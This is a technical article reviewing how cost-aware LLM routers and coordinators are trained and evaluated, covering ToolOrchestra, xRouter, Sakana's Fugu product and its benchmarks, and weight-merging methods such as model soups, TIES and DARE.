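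The rescaling also makes easy tasks useful for training. When every plan for a question succeeds, the Conductor's reward provides no training signal for GRPO, the algorithm that trained both systems. Under ToolOrchestra's reward, the successful attempts still differ in cost and time, so the coordinator can learn cheaper or faster ways to solve the task.

The preference term is less convincing. In one example, a company employee has confidential files and wants to avoid outside services. The weights are 1 for local search and two open-weight models, and 0 for web search and two OpenAI models. Because the weights can't be negative, the term doesn't directly penalize calls to outside services, but extra calls to the preferred tools raise the reward even if the task didn't need them. An operator with confidential data would be safer removing the outside tools from the list.

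### Results and costs

Su and colleagues used three benchmarks: the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions; FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles; and τ²-Bench, which tests customer service with software tools. Cost and time are averages per question over HLE and FRAMES. "Basic tools" are search, code and the benchmark's own functions.

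| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no tools | 23.4 | 66.3 | – | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5, tools and models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, tools and models | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, tools and models | 32.8 | 74.2 | 75.6 | 29.7 | 21.2 |
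| Qwen3-8B, tools and models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B, tools and models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

Orchestrator-8B is Qwen3-8B after training, so the last two rows show the effect of training. Scores rose by 6.5 to 7.9 points while the cost fell by two thirds. Average calls to GPT-5 fell from six to 1.6 per task, and the trained model relied more on GPT-5-mini and local search. Su and colleagues didn't report a version trained on outcome alone, so it's unclear how much of the saving came from rewarding lower spending.

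Orchestrator-8B leads GPT-5 with basic tools by 2.0 to 2.5 points at 30 percent of the cost, and the cost saving is the stronger result. The lead on FRAMES amounts to about 19 questions in 824, though the paper's abstract describes the lead on FRAMES and τ²-Bench as "a wide margin". On τ²-Bench, OpenAI reported 84.2 for GPT-5, higher than Orchestrator-8B's score, but Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce that figure and got 77.7.

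GPT-5 did much worse when it could call other models than when it had only basic tools. It called GPT-5-mini 5.6 times per task and itself only 2.7 times. In a pilot test on 300 HLE problems, Su and colleagues told untrained coordinators to get the best results at the lowest cost, but this instruction was evidently not enough to make them choose well. GPT-5 called itself or GPT-5-mini in 98 percent of cases, and Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 in 73 percent.

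When given a different set of models to coordinate, Orchestrator-8B still beat every untrained coordinator, but its HLE score fell to 22.0, its τ²-Bench score fell to 48.8, and its cost rose to 34.8 cents. Much of the change could be because the new set lacked GPT-5 and included the expensive Claude Opus 4.1. Su and colleagues describe the new models as unseen in training, but one of them, Gemma 3 27B, also appears in their list of training tools.

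The team also tested how well coordinators follow users' preferences, and Orchestrator-8B scored highest on all three benchmarks. A wrong answer scores 0 on this measure, so part of the lead reflects accuracy. According to NVIDIA's project page, *ToolOrchestra*, the team hadn't tried coordinators larger than 8B or tested areas such as code generation.

### Router-R1 and xRouter

Zhang, Feng and You (2025), in *Router-R1*, trained models with three billion weights to alternate between reasoning and calls to six open-weight workers, with at most four calls per question. The price of a call is the worker's price per token times the number of tokens it writes. This leaves out input tokens. The reward for a readable response is

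(1 − α) × correctness + α × cheapness

where cheapness runs from 0 to 1. Unlike ToolOrchestra's reward, this one pays for cheap wrong answers. With α at 0.9, the cheapest wrong answer earns 0.9 and the most expensive right answer earns 0.1.

The main results used α = 0, so they come from a coordinator with no incentive to save. A separate test varied α on four question-answering benchmarks. These averages are calculated from its results, with cost in the paper's own units:

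| Version | Exact answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 39% | 135 |
| α = 0.6 | 39% | 116 |
| α = 0.7 | 27% | 27 |
| α = 0.8 | 26% | 26 |
| α = 0.9 | 23% | 6 |
| Always call the largest worker | 30% | 20 |

The averages don't support Zhang, Feng and You's conclusion that moderate values of α beat the other methods on both accuracy and efficiency. At 0.6, the coordinator was more accurate than always calling the largest worker but cost six times as much, and at 0.7 it was both less accurate and more expensive. Most of the change happened between those two settings, so an operator would have had trouble finding a middle ground.

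The software company Salesforce built xRouter, which Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, describe. It's a seven-billion-weight model that can answer a question itself or call any of 12 others. It adds up the cost of all calls and uses the reward

success × (K − λ × cost)

where K is a fixed bonus for success. Failure earns nothing, so a cheap wrong answer has no advantage. An expensive failure also costs no more than a cheap one, which slightly favours strong workers. With K = 1, the two workers in the invented example tie at λ = 1.23 instead of 1.

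The best of three versions averaged 72.6 percent on eight mathematics and programming benchmarks, at 0.58 cents per question. GPT-5 in the same role, free to answer or delegate, averaged 74.5 percent at 2.73 cents. The trained version is good value compared with GPT-5. Compared with the smaller, untrained GPT-5-nano, which averaged 71.1 percent at 0.31 cents, it scored 1.5 points higher at nearly twice the cost.

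Qian and colleagues also compare xRouter with models working alone, but some of those scores look wrong. They report 17.6 percent for GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, whereas Nielsen and colleagues measured 57.5 percent even with short answers. The teams may have used different versions of the benchmark, but that is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap.

Raising the cost penalty didn't reliably reduce spending. At λ = 1, 2 and 3, the average cost was 0.69, 0.58 and 0.65 cents. Each setting had only one trained router, so chance could explain the rise from λ = 2 to λ = 3. A larger problem, which Qian and colleagues acknowledge, is that xRouter usually picked a model and formatted its response, and never learned to switch models after seeing intermediate results. They conclude that for many applications a single capable model may be the better investment.

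### A small weight on cost

In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept the cost term in the reward small. Their coordinator, which also has seven billion weights, divides a task into subtasks and picks a worker and a type of action for each. A correct attempt receives a reward between 0.9 and 1, depending on cost. A wrong attempt receives at most 0.1, given for a well-formed plan, so it always scores lower than a correct one, however little it costs.

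The coordinator learned from 61,201 successful example runs before reinforcement learning. With workers that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, it averaged 77.0 percent on 13 benchmarks, ahead of all 22 other systems tested, including ToolOrchestra, Router-R1 and xRouter. It scored roughly 16 percent higher than the strongest workflow system, at about a tenth of the cost per question. Cui and colleagues attribute the savings to the coordinator's freedom to send a simple question straight to one cheap worker. The result doesn't show that the cost term made the coordinator cheap.

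### Always the cheapest worker

A coordinator can drift to the cheapest worker even when k is reasonable. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, and if all of them fail, their rewards differ only because of cost. Suppose four failed attempts cost $0.02, $0.04, $0.06 and $0.08. Under the simple reward, the cheapest gets an advantage of 1.34, so training makes it more likely. Lowering k doesn't change this advantage, because the differences between rewards and the standard deviation GRPO divides them by shrink in the same proportion. Giving every failure a reward of 0 solves the problem, but the coordinator then learns nothing from tasks it always fails.

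Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, identified this risk while training a router to pick GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini at each step of tasks that took about 20 steps. Their remedy has three parts:

1. They ran each task five times with only the small model and five times with only the large one. This sorted tasks into easy (the small model succeeds at least four times out of five), hard (the small model is unreliable but the large one can succeed) and intractable (the large model fails every time).
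2. The router first learned from examples. On easy and intractable tasks it copied the small model's runs. On hard tasks it copied the cheapest successful run from a sample that mixed the two models in different proportions.
3. Reinforcement learning then added a bonus for solving hard tasks and compared each attempt with the group average or the copied example, whichever had the higher reward.

On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the router solved more than 63 percent of tasks at $0.125 each, about the same as using GPT-4.1 throughout. It spent 52 percent of its budget on hard tasks. A router trained with ordinary reinforcement learning spent 37.5 percent of its budget on intractable tasks, which made up only 26 percent of the total. That router wasted money rather than always choosing the cheap model, so the experiment supports the new training method more than it supports the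 claim that ordinary reinforcement learning makes routers always choose the cheap model. Removing the bonus for hard tasks did make the router too cautious, and its success rate stopped rising early.

### Always the strongest worker

If k is close to zero, a coordinator gains almost nothing by choosing the cheaper of two workers that would both succeed. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, found this problem in routers trained on measured scores. On RouterBench, a benchmark with 11 models, several routers sent nearly every question to GPT-4 once the budget allowed it. A perfect router that chose the cheapest model when several tied for best would have sent GPT-4 fewer than 20 percent of the questions.

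Models with different prices did equally well on 94.7 percent of RouterBench questions. The routers' scores generally favored strong models, and this bias decided most of these ties. One type of router favored the expensive model in 97.6 percent of them. When Lai and colleagues removed each model's average score, leaving only the part that varied by question, the bias disappeared, but errors often increased.

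Their own router, EquiRouter, learns to rank better answers first and, among equally good ones, the cheaper first. It matched the strongest single model on four benchmarks at 78 to 95 percent of that model's cost. A router trained by subtracting a cost penalty instead did not match the strongest model on any of the four. Most of EquiRouter's improvement came from parts of its design other than the tie-breaking rule, since removing that rule raised its relative cost by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

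### When prices and budgets change

In the earlier invented example with k at 2, the cheap worker is the better choice. If the strong worker's price falls from $0.11 to $0.04, its average reward rises to 0.72, above the cheap worker's 0.68. A router that predicts quality and applies prices afterwards needs only the new price to switch. A coordinator trained under the old prices will keep calling the cheap worker unless it reads current prices and has learned to use them.

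ToolOrchestra and xRouter both varied prices during training for this reason. When Su and colleagues switched to another supplier's price list, Orchestrator-8B kept its scores and its cost fell from 9.2 to 7.5 cents. This was a mild test, since the new prices changed the untrained coordinators' costs by at most 9 percent and didn't include a large price cut or a change in which model was cheapest. When Qian and colleagues added five new models to xRouter's pool, its scores held or improved, but it chose more expensive models and its costs rose.

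A fixed penalty also adapts poorly to a strict spending limit. Zhang, Xia and colleagues limited how often their router could call GPT-4.1 on each ALFWorld task. With five calls allowed, a router trained with a high penalty solved 54.2 percent of tasks, compared with 48.0 percent for one trained with a low penalty. With 15 calls allowed, the high-penalty router solved only 55.5 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for the low-penalty router, because it used just 55 percent of its allowance. They recommend training routers to take the remaining budget into account.

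*CodeRescue* (2026) describes another approach, a router for coding agents that the operator can set to different budgets without retraining. At about a quarter of a cent per task, it solved 71.7 percent of tasks. Always escalating to the stronger option solved 68.6 percent and cost nearly three times as much. At just over half a cent per task, the router solved 81.7 percent.

A router can also keep learning while in use. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) compares such a router with the automatic one from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Both routers chose among the same 39 models for the same 844 programming problems. With a total budget of $0.81, the learning router solved 682 problems, while OpenRouter's solved 372 in its cost-saving mode. The experiment used only one ordering of the problems, and failures during the run prevented a clean comparison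 at larger budgets.

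## Sakana Fugu, a coordinator sold as a single model

In June 2026, Sakana AI released Sakana Fugu, a commercial product based on TRINITY and the Conductor. A customer's software sends a request to one address and receives one answer, as it would from an ordinary model, while Fugu selects which workers to call. The product started as two models. The basic one, also named Fugu, follows TRINITY and picks one worker per turn. Fugu-Ultra follows the Conductor and writes workflows of up to five steps. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company trained both and names Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 among the workers. According to *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task*, the company has not disclosed the training data or the coordinators' architecture and size.

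### A router without roles

Fugu keeps TRINITY's selection head and singular-value multipliers but drops the thinker, solver and verifier roles. The head outputs only a score for each worker.

Dropping the roles may reduce Fugu's accuracy. In TRINITY's tests, the version without roles scored 3.4 points lower on average. Sakana AI made the change for speed and gives no figures for its effect on Fugu's scores. Any loss probably matters less in coding, because a coding assistant already runs the program and sends any errors back to the model.

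Training has two stages. In the first, every worker attempts each question several times, and the average of its marks becomes its score on that question. A softmax then turns the scores into target probabilities:

target for a worker = exp(its score / τ) / (sum of exp(score / τ) over all workers)

The temperature τ (tau) controls how strongly the targets favour the best worker. Suppose three workers score 1, 0.5 and 0, and τ is 0.5. Dividing the scores by τ gives 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives targets of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With τ at 0.1, the best worker's target would be above 0.99.

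Fugu learns to match these targets by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

sum over workers of target × ln(target / Fugu's probability)

This value is zero when the two sets agree, and it would be 0.27 if Fugu gave each of the three workers a probability of one third.

These soft targets fix a problem with the supervised coordinator in the TRINITY paper, which was trained on labels that each named a single worker, with ties broken at random. If two workers score 1 and the third scores 0, each of the first two gets a target of 0.47, so neither is arbitrarily labeled the best. The targets also record how much better one worker is than another, which a ranking would not.

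However, sampling workers from the soft target can lower the score. In the example, drawing them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 would score 0.79 on average, while always calling the best worker would score 1. Choosing the most probable worker avoids this loss, and so does a low τ. The technical report doesn't give the value of τ.

The second stage trains Fugu on whole coding tasks with sep-CMA-ES, the evolutionary algorithm also used for TRINITY. Sakana AI built these tasks from real sessions in the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Fugu picks a worker at every turn, and the workers read a codebase, edit files, run programs and respond to errors. As in TRINITY, only success at the end of the task earns a reward.

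This stage can teach Fugu about differences between models that single questions don't reveal. Some models plan well but make mistakes when they edit files or use tools, while others do worse on reasoning benchmarks but work more reliably inside a coding assistant. Sakana AI found evolution much more stable than further supervised training on the same tasks, but published no scores comparing the two. Evolution gets little information from each long run, so it makes sense to start it from a router that already chooses fairly well.

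### Tool calls inside a workflow

Fugu-Ultra learned through GRPO to write workflows, with the same reward as the Conductor. Its main addition is support for tools. A language model can't open a file or run a program itself, so it writes a request, known as a tool call. The customer's software carries out the request and returns the result in a new message. A single model is the only possible recipient of that result, but with Ultra any worker in the workflow may have made the call, and the customer's software has no record of which one.

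Ultra therefore records which worker made each call and where that worker is in the workflow. Without this record, GPT-5.5 might receive the contents of a file meant for Opus, and the system would lose track of which subtask was under way.

Ultra also isolates the workers from one another within a workflow. Each can access its own tool calls and whatever the workflow's access list allows of the others' work. Sakana AI intends this to prevent what it calls "orchestration collapse", in which the first worker to use the tools sets the direction and the rest follow it, adding little.

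An example from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, shows why that matters. A program returned an error when a user registered an additional device for one-time passwords. Opus traced the error through the server's code but did not find the cause. GPT-5.5 then examined the problem afresh and found that the fault was in the client program. Opus used that finding to write the fix. If GPT-5.5 had first read all of Opus's searches on the server, it might well have kept looking there.

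If workers were isolated over a whole conversation, they would have to reopen files that earlier workers had already read, because each new message from the customer can start a new workflow. Ultra therefore lets workers see the tool calls from previous workflows in the same conversation. Sakana AI does not report scores with and without these three features, so the only support for their value is the reasoning and a few examples.

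### The June results

Sakana AI compared both coordinators with the three named workers on 11 benchmarks. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best single worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
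| LiveCodeBench Pro | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5) |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
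| MRCRv2 (retrieval from long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |
| Average | 74.4 | 71.9 | 72.8 |

Ultra beat the best worker on seven benchmarks, tied on one and lost on three. Fugu won seven and lost four, two of them badly. On SWE-Bench Pro it scored ten points below Opus and about the same as GPT-5.5 (58.6), so it seems to have benefited little from having Opus in the pool.

GPT-5.5 had the best average of any single worker, 70.5. A rule that used the best worker for each benchmark would have averaged 72.8, which is higher than Fugu's average and about 60 percent of the way from GPT-5.5's to Ultra's. Ultra beat that rule by 1.5 points, about the same as the Conductor's margin over the equivalent rule when the Conductor's workers had no output limits.

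Ultra leads by only five questions in 2,500 on Humanity's Last Exam and by two or three in 198 on GPQA Diamond. Its leads on SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and LiveCodeBench are larger, between 3.9 and 4.7 points.

But the comparison isn't fully controlled. Most baseline scores came from the models' providers or from public leaderboards. LiveCodeBench Pro, where Ultra led by 2.4 points, was the only benchmark on which Sakana AI ran all the baselines itself. On LiveCodeBench, it fixed grading software that rejected correct programs if they read their input in a certain way, but it took the workers' scores from the testing company Vals AI. On SciCode, it updated outdated software packages that had caused correct solutions to fail, but it took the workers' scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The fixes are reasonable, but if the outside graders lacked them, the workers lost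 points for answers that would have counted as correct for Fugu.

Fugu, which beat GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, picks a worker at every turn, so two workers can contribute to one solution. A router that picks only one worker per question can't do better than the best single worker on each question. In one task, GPT-5.5 hit a conflict while merging two versions of a program. Fugu then switched to Opus, which resolved it and found that the correct rule was in neither version.

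Ultra sometimes combined partial answers too. On a question about the computer game *Heroes of Might and Magic III*, Gemini got one statistic wrong and GPT-5.5 misapplied a rule. Ultra then called Gemini again with both attempts, and Gemini combined the correct parts. Sakana AI chose these examples to illustrate success, so they don't show how often combining answers works or how often it spoils a correct one.

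### Research, old letters and a stock

The technical report also includes longer tests against the same three workers, which it anonymises as Models A, B and C. In AutoResearch, an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model and keeps the changes that reduce the model's prediction error. Each system ran 123 experiments, three times over. Lower numbers are better:

| System | Average final error | Spread between runs | Best run |
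|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra | 0.9774 | 0.0019 | 0.9748 |
| Model C | 0.9781 | 0.0011 | 0.9766 |
| Model B | 0.9793 | 0.0025 | 0.9758 |
| Model A | 0.9822 | 0.0017 | 0.9799 |

Ultra's lead over Model C is 0.0007, well below the spread of either system, so three runs can't establish which is better. Sakana AI concludes that Ultra improves both peak performance and consistency, but the consistency claim holds only against Model B, since the other two models varied less than Ultra.

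Ultra's clearest win was in recovering the reading order of classical Japanese letters whose characters are scattered across the page. Each model wrote and repeatedly revised a program for the task. Ultra's program scored 0.776, against 0.642 for the best single worker. The set had only 25 pages, and the best program seems to have been chosen and scored on the same pages, so the result may not carry over to other letters.

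In a trading simulation, Ultra turned $10,000 into $11,943 on average over five runs, a gain of about 19 percent, while the other models gained less than 15 percent. The simulation covered one stock over one 50-week period, and Sakana AI warns that the result may not transfer to other assets or periods.

### Later versions

Sakana AI has changed the pool with almost every release. *Sakana Fugu*, the announcement of the April test version, compared it with Gemini 3.1, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Ultra scored 95.1 on GPQA Diamond at that point and gained only 0.4 points by June, although newer versions of GPT and Opus had come out. Scores on GPQA Diamond are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer show much improvement.

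Sakana AI released Ultra v1.1 in July. *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points over the first version at the same price, after the company added newer workers. It also says v1.1 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning without Fable in the pool. Customers could now use Fugu inside Claude Code.

In the same month the company released a version for computer security. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reports success rates of 86.9 percent on CyberGym and 72.1 percent on CTI-REALM, two security benchmarks, and describes these as comparable to those of specialised models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

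Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) describes two more versions, which followed on September 11. Fugu Max is meant to keep costs low, and Ultra v2 is meant to get the highest scores.

| Version | Pool | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu (June) | Includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Standard rate of the top worker |
| Fugu-Ultra (June) | A larger pool that includes the same three | $5 / $30 |
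| Fugu-Ultra v1.1 (July) | Newer models, without Fable 5 | $5 / $30 |
| Fugu Max (September) | The largest, with many open-weight models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron | $2 / $6 |
| Fugu Ultra v2 (September) | Without Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra | $5 / $30 |

*Fugu Blends Models Task by Task* gives the June prices and reports that Ultra's rates double for contexts above 272,000 tokens. OpenRouter's *Fugu Ultra v2* lists the price of the current Ultra.

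Ultra v2 scored best or tied for best on five of eight benchmarks. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, it scored 48.3, against 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Opus 5. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, it scored 74.3. Fugu Max scored best on six benchmarks when compared with similarly priced models. Both counts include SWEFish, an internal benchmark that Sakana AI built from its own coding work and whose scores outsiders can't check.

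In December, Sakana AI (2026) began offering eligible startups up to $1,500 of credit for Fugu Max and another of its models, and announced that it would add Fugu to its new phone app.

### Independent tests and cost

All the Fugu scores above come from Sakana AI's own tests. The claim that Fugu matches Fable 5 and Mythos Preview also comes from the company, according to *Sakana AI launches Fugu and Fugu Ultra* (van Weelie, 2026). Ultra gives up speed for quality, according to the technical report. This fits the design, since each step of a workflow may have to wait for the one before it.

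Sakana AI also quotes customers from its test programme of nearly 500 users. One software engineer said Ultra raised more than 20 issues in a code review where other tools raised about three. The quotation doesn't include how many of Ultra's issues were real faults.

More importantly, Sakana AI hasn't published a comparison in which each system uses equal resources. Its main June table gives scores without the tokens, money or time each system used, although the TRINITY and Conductor papers both reported token counts. A workflow may call five workers, each with unlimited tool use. GPT-5.5 might also do better if it could use the same resources to check its own work. Neither June coordinator's reward took resource use into account, so training didn't encourage them to economise.

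The September release partly answers this. Sakana AI plotted Fugu Max's scores against its price and found that on seven of ten benchmarks, no single model in the comparison scored as high for the same price or less. The company says Max's output price is 40 to 60 percent lower than those of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, which implies that those models cost between $10 and $15 per million output tokens.

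However, the cost of a task depends on how many tokens are billed as well as the price of each. Suppose a rival charges $12 per million output tokens, twice Max's price. If Max uses three times as many billable tokens for the same task, it costs 50 percent more. A fair test would give each system the same tasks and compare the final bills.

The same problem affects Sakana AI's claim that, on DeepSWE, Ultra v2 beat models costing three to five times as much per token. GPT-6 Astra, at $10 and $50, costs at most twice as much as Ultra v2, so the claim must refer to other models. The comparison also omits how many tokens each system used.

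### What customers can't see

Customers don't see Fugu's workflow, which Sakana AI presents as an advantage. According to its launch post, *Sakana Fugu*, the system handles model selection, delegation and checking internally so that the complexity "never reaches your code". This is convenient for many customers, since running several models means managing several accounts, formats and kinds of failure.

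If Ultra returns faulty code, the customer can't tell whether Ultra assigned the step to the wrong worker, wrote a poor instruction, or combined two good answers badly. Results may also change when Sakana AI changes the pool of workers.

Privacy is another concern, because the customer's data may go to several companies. To address this, Sakana AI lets customers exclude particular models or suppliers. The product page, also titled *Sakana Fugu*, recommends this for meeting data, privacy and compliance requirements. The launch post mentioned the option only for the basic Fugu model. Excluding a supplier keeps data from going to it, which is enough for some legal requirements, but doesn't reveal which of the remaining workers handled a given request.

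### Independence from a single supplier

Sakana AI has also marketed Fugu as protection against losing access to a model. According to *Fugu Ultra vs Fable 5 & Mythos* (2026), an article by the software company Lushbinary, the US Commerce Department suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. Fugu went on sale ten days later. In the launch post, Sakana AI promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" and said the workers were entirely swappable, so Fugu could route around any supplier that restricted access.

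The design does make it easy to remove a worker. Fugu's selection head scores each worker separately, so the system can ignore the removed worker's score and choose among the rest. If the first worker in the softmax example were removed, the probabilities of the other two would rise from 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.73 and 0.27. According to the technical report, customers can exclude models without retraining.

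Adding a worker is harder than removing one, so "swappable" describes removal better than replacement. The selection head needs a new row of weights and must be trained to predict when the new worker is likely to succeed. Sakana AI says on its GitHub page that it updates the pool and retrains its coordinators as new models appear, so customers don't have to do this work.

Removing a worker can also lower quality substantially. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 and the next-best worker 58.6. If Anthropic withdrew Opus, Ultra would have to make up more than ten points through better workflows to match what Opus did alone. On GPQA Diamond, losing Gemini would matter much less, because GPT-5.5 scored only 0.7 points lower. Sakana AI could measure the effect directly by removing each supplier in turn and repeating the benchmarks, but the June report contains no such test.

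The June pool also depended heavily on the United States. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are all American companies, so a single US rule could have cut off all three named workers at once. *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task* mentions US moves to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well as Fable 5. Having several suppliers helps most when their models become unavailable for unrelated reasons, such as a technical failure or a commercial dispute, and much less when one government regulates them all.

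Fugu Max deals with this risk better because it uses many open-weight models. A company that has already downloaded a model's weights can keep running it if the developer stops offering access. The evidence for Ultra v2 is weaker. Sakana AI says that Ultra v2 doesn't depend on individual closed models, and that it reached its scores without Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. This shows that Ultra v2 can do without those three models, but not how it would perform with only open-weight workers.

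Customers also come to depend on Sakana AI itself. According to the product page, Fugu isn't yet available in the European Union or the European Economic Area because the company is still working to comply with the EU's data-protection law and other rules. A customer there who lost access to an American model in June couldn't have replaced it with Fugu. Customers elsewhere would lose access to the whole pool of models through Fugu if the service failed or Sakana AI withdrew it.

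Sakana AI is now developing a worker of its own, Sawara, which will be its first language model built entirely from scratch. The company plans to begin training the small version in December 2026 and to release the weights in spring 2027 if all goes well. If Sawara is good enough to handle much of Fugu's work, Fugu would have at least one worker that no other supplier could withdraw.

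## Evolutionary merging of models with a common ancestor

Sakana AI worked on merging before it built coordinators. In March 2024 its researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to merge a Japanese-language model with two mathematics models, and the result solved far more Japanese maths problems than any of the three alone. Other developers had made all three by fine-tuning the open-weight model Mistral 7B, which means training it further on narrower data. This common ancestor makes simple merging possible. The merged model answers each question in a single call.

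### Averaging copies of one model

The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights. Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the copy that scores best and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of the copies instead. A uniform soup averages all of them. To make a greedy soup, they started with the best copy, tried adding the others in order of their scores, and kept each one only if the average did at least as well on held-out data.

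They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images with text, 72 times to classify the photographs in a standard dataset called ImageNet. They also tested the results on five sets of less typical images, including sketches. Scores are percentages:

| Method | ImageNet | Less typical images | Models run per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single copy | 80.38 | 47.83 | 1 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 | 1 |
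| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 | 1 |
| Ensemble (average of outputs) | 81.19 | 50.77 | 72 |

The greedy soup was nearly as accurate as the ensemble and took 1/72 of the compute to run. It beat the best copy slightly on ImageNet and by about three points on the less typical images. But these copies had all learned the same task, and combining models with different skills is harder.

### Task vectors

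For different skills, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) works with the changes that fine-tuning made. A task vector is the list of those changes: the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's. Merging adds several of them to the base:

merged weights = base weights + λ₁ × task vector 1 + λ₂ × task vector 2 + …

Here each λ sets how much of a task vector to add and is unrelated to the weight on cost in a router's scoring rule. With two models and both λs at 0.5, the result is the plain average of the two models.

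Suppose a model has only three weights. A Japanese model and a mathematics model agree on how to change the first weight, disagree on the second and barely change the third:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Japanese task vector | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Mathematics task vector | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Merged by plain average | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
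| Merged by TIES | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Merged by DARE, one random draw | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

The plain average works well for the first weight. For the second, the two changes nearly cancel, leaving a change of +0.1 in the merged model, which suits neither skill.

TIES, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, deals with such conflicts in three steps:

1. Trim: keep only the largest changes in each task vector. Keeping two of three here removes both changes to the third weight.
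2. Choose a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total. For the second weight, +0.6 outweighs −0.4, so the sign is positive.
3. Average only the changes that have the chosen sign. The first weight gets the mean of 0.4 and 0.2, and the second gets the full 0.6.

The merged model keeps the Japanese model's change to the second weight and drops the mathematics model's. TIES is based on the assumption that keeping one complete change is better than letting two cancel. Yadav and colleagues found that models keeping only the largest 20 percent of their changes did about as well as the full versions, so trimming is safer than it looks.

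DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), drops changes at random. If the drop rate is p, it divides the remaining changes by 1 − p to compensate, so they double when p is 0.5. In the table's draw, the Japanese model keeps only its second change, now +1.2, and the mathematics model keeps its first and third, now +0.4 and +0.2. Averaging the two lists gives +0.2, +0.6 and +0.1. The conflict over the second weight is gone because DARE kept only one of the two changes to it. With p at 0.9, it would keep both only one time in a hundred.

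Each change keeps its original value on average, because it is zero in half the draws and doubled in the other half. A single draw is very inaccurate for three weights, but a real layer adds up thousands of terms, so most of the errors cancel. Yu and colleagues could drop 90 percent of the changes, and sometimes 99 percent, with little effect on a model's scores. DARE works only when the changes are small. Ordinary fine-tuning changed most weights by less than 0.002, but further training on large amounts of text can change them by about 0.03, and DARE then fails.

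*MetaGPT* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for choosing the λs that needs no data. Each λ is the squared length of its task vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the task vectors. Merging three Llama 2 models this way gave an average of 31.5 percent over six benchmarks, compared with 30.6 for plain averaging and 28.3 for the best of the three models. The merged model was worse than the mathematics model on grade-school maths (45.4 against 47.2) and worse than the coding model at writing programs.

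### Why a common ancestor matters

An average of two models lies at the midpoint of a straight line between their weights. Two good endpoints don't guarantee a good midpoint. To check, researchers build a series of models along the line,

(1 − t) × weights of A + t × weights of B

with t running from 0 to 1, and measure the error of each. A rise in error along the way is called a barrier. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) calls two networks linearly mode connected if the barrier is approximately zero.

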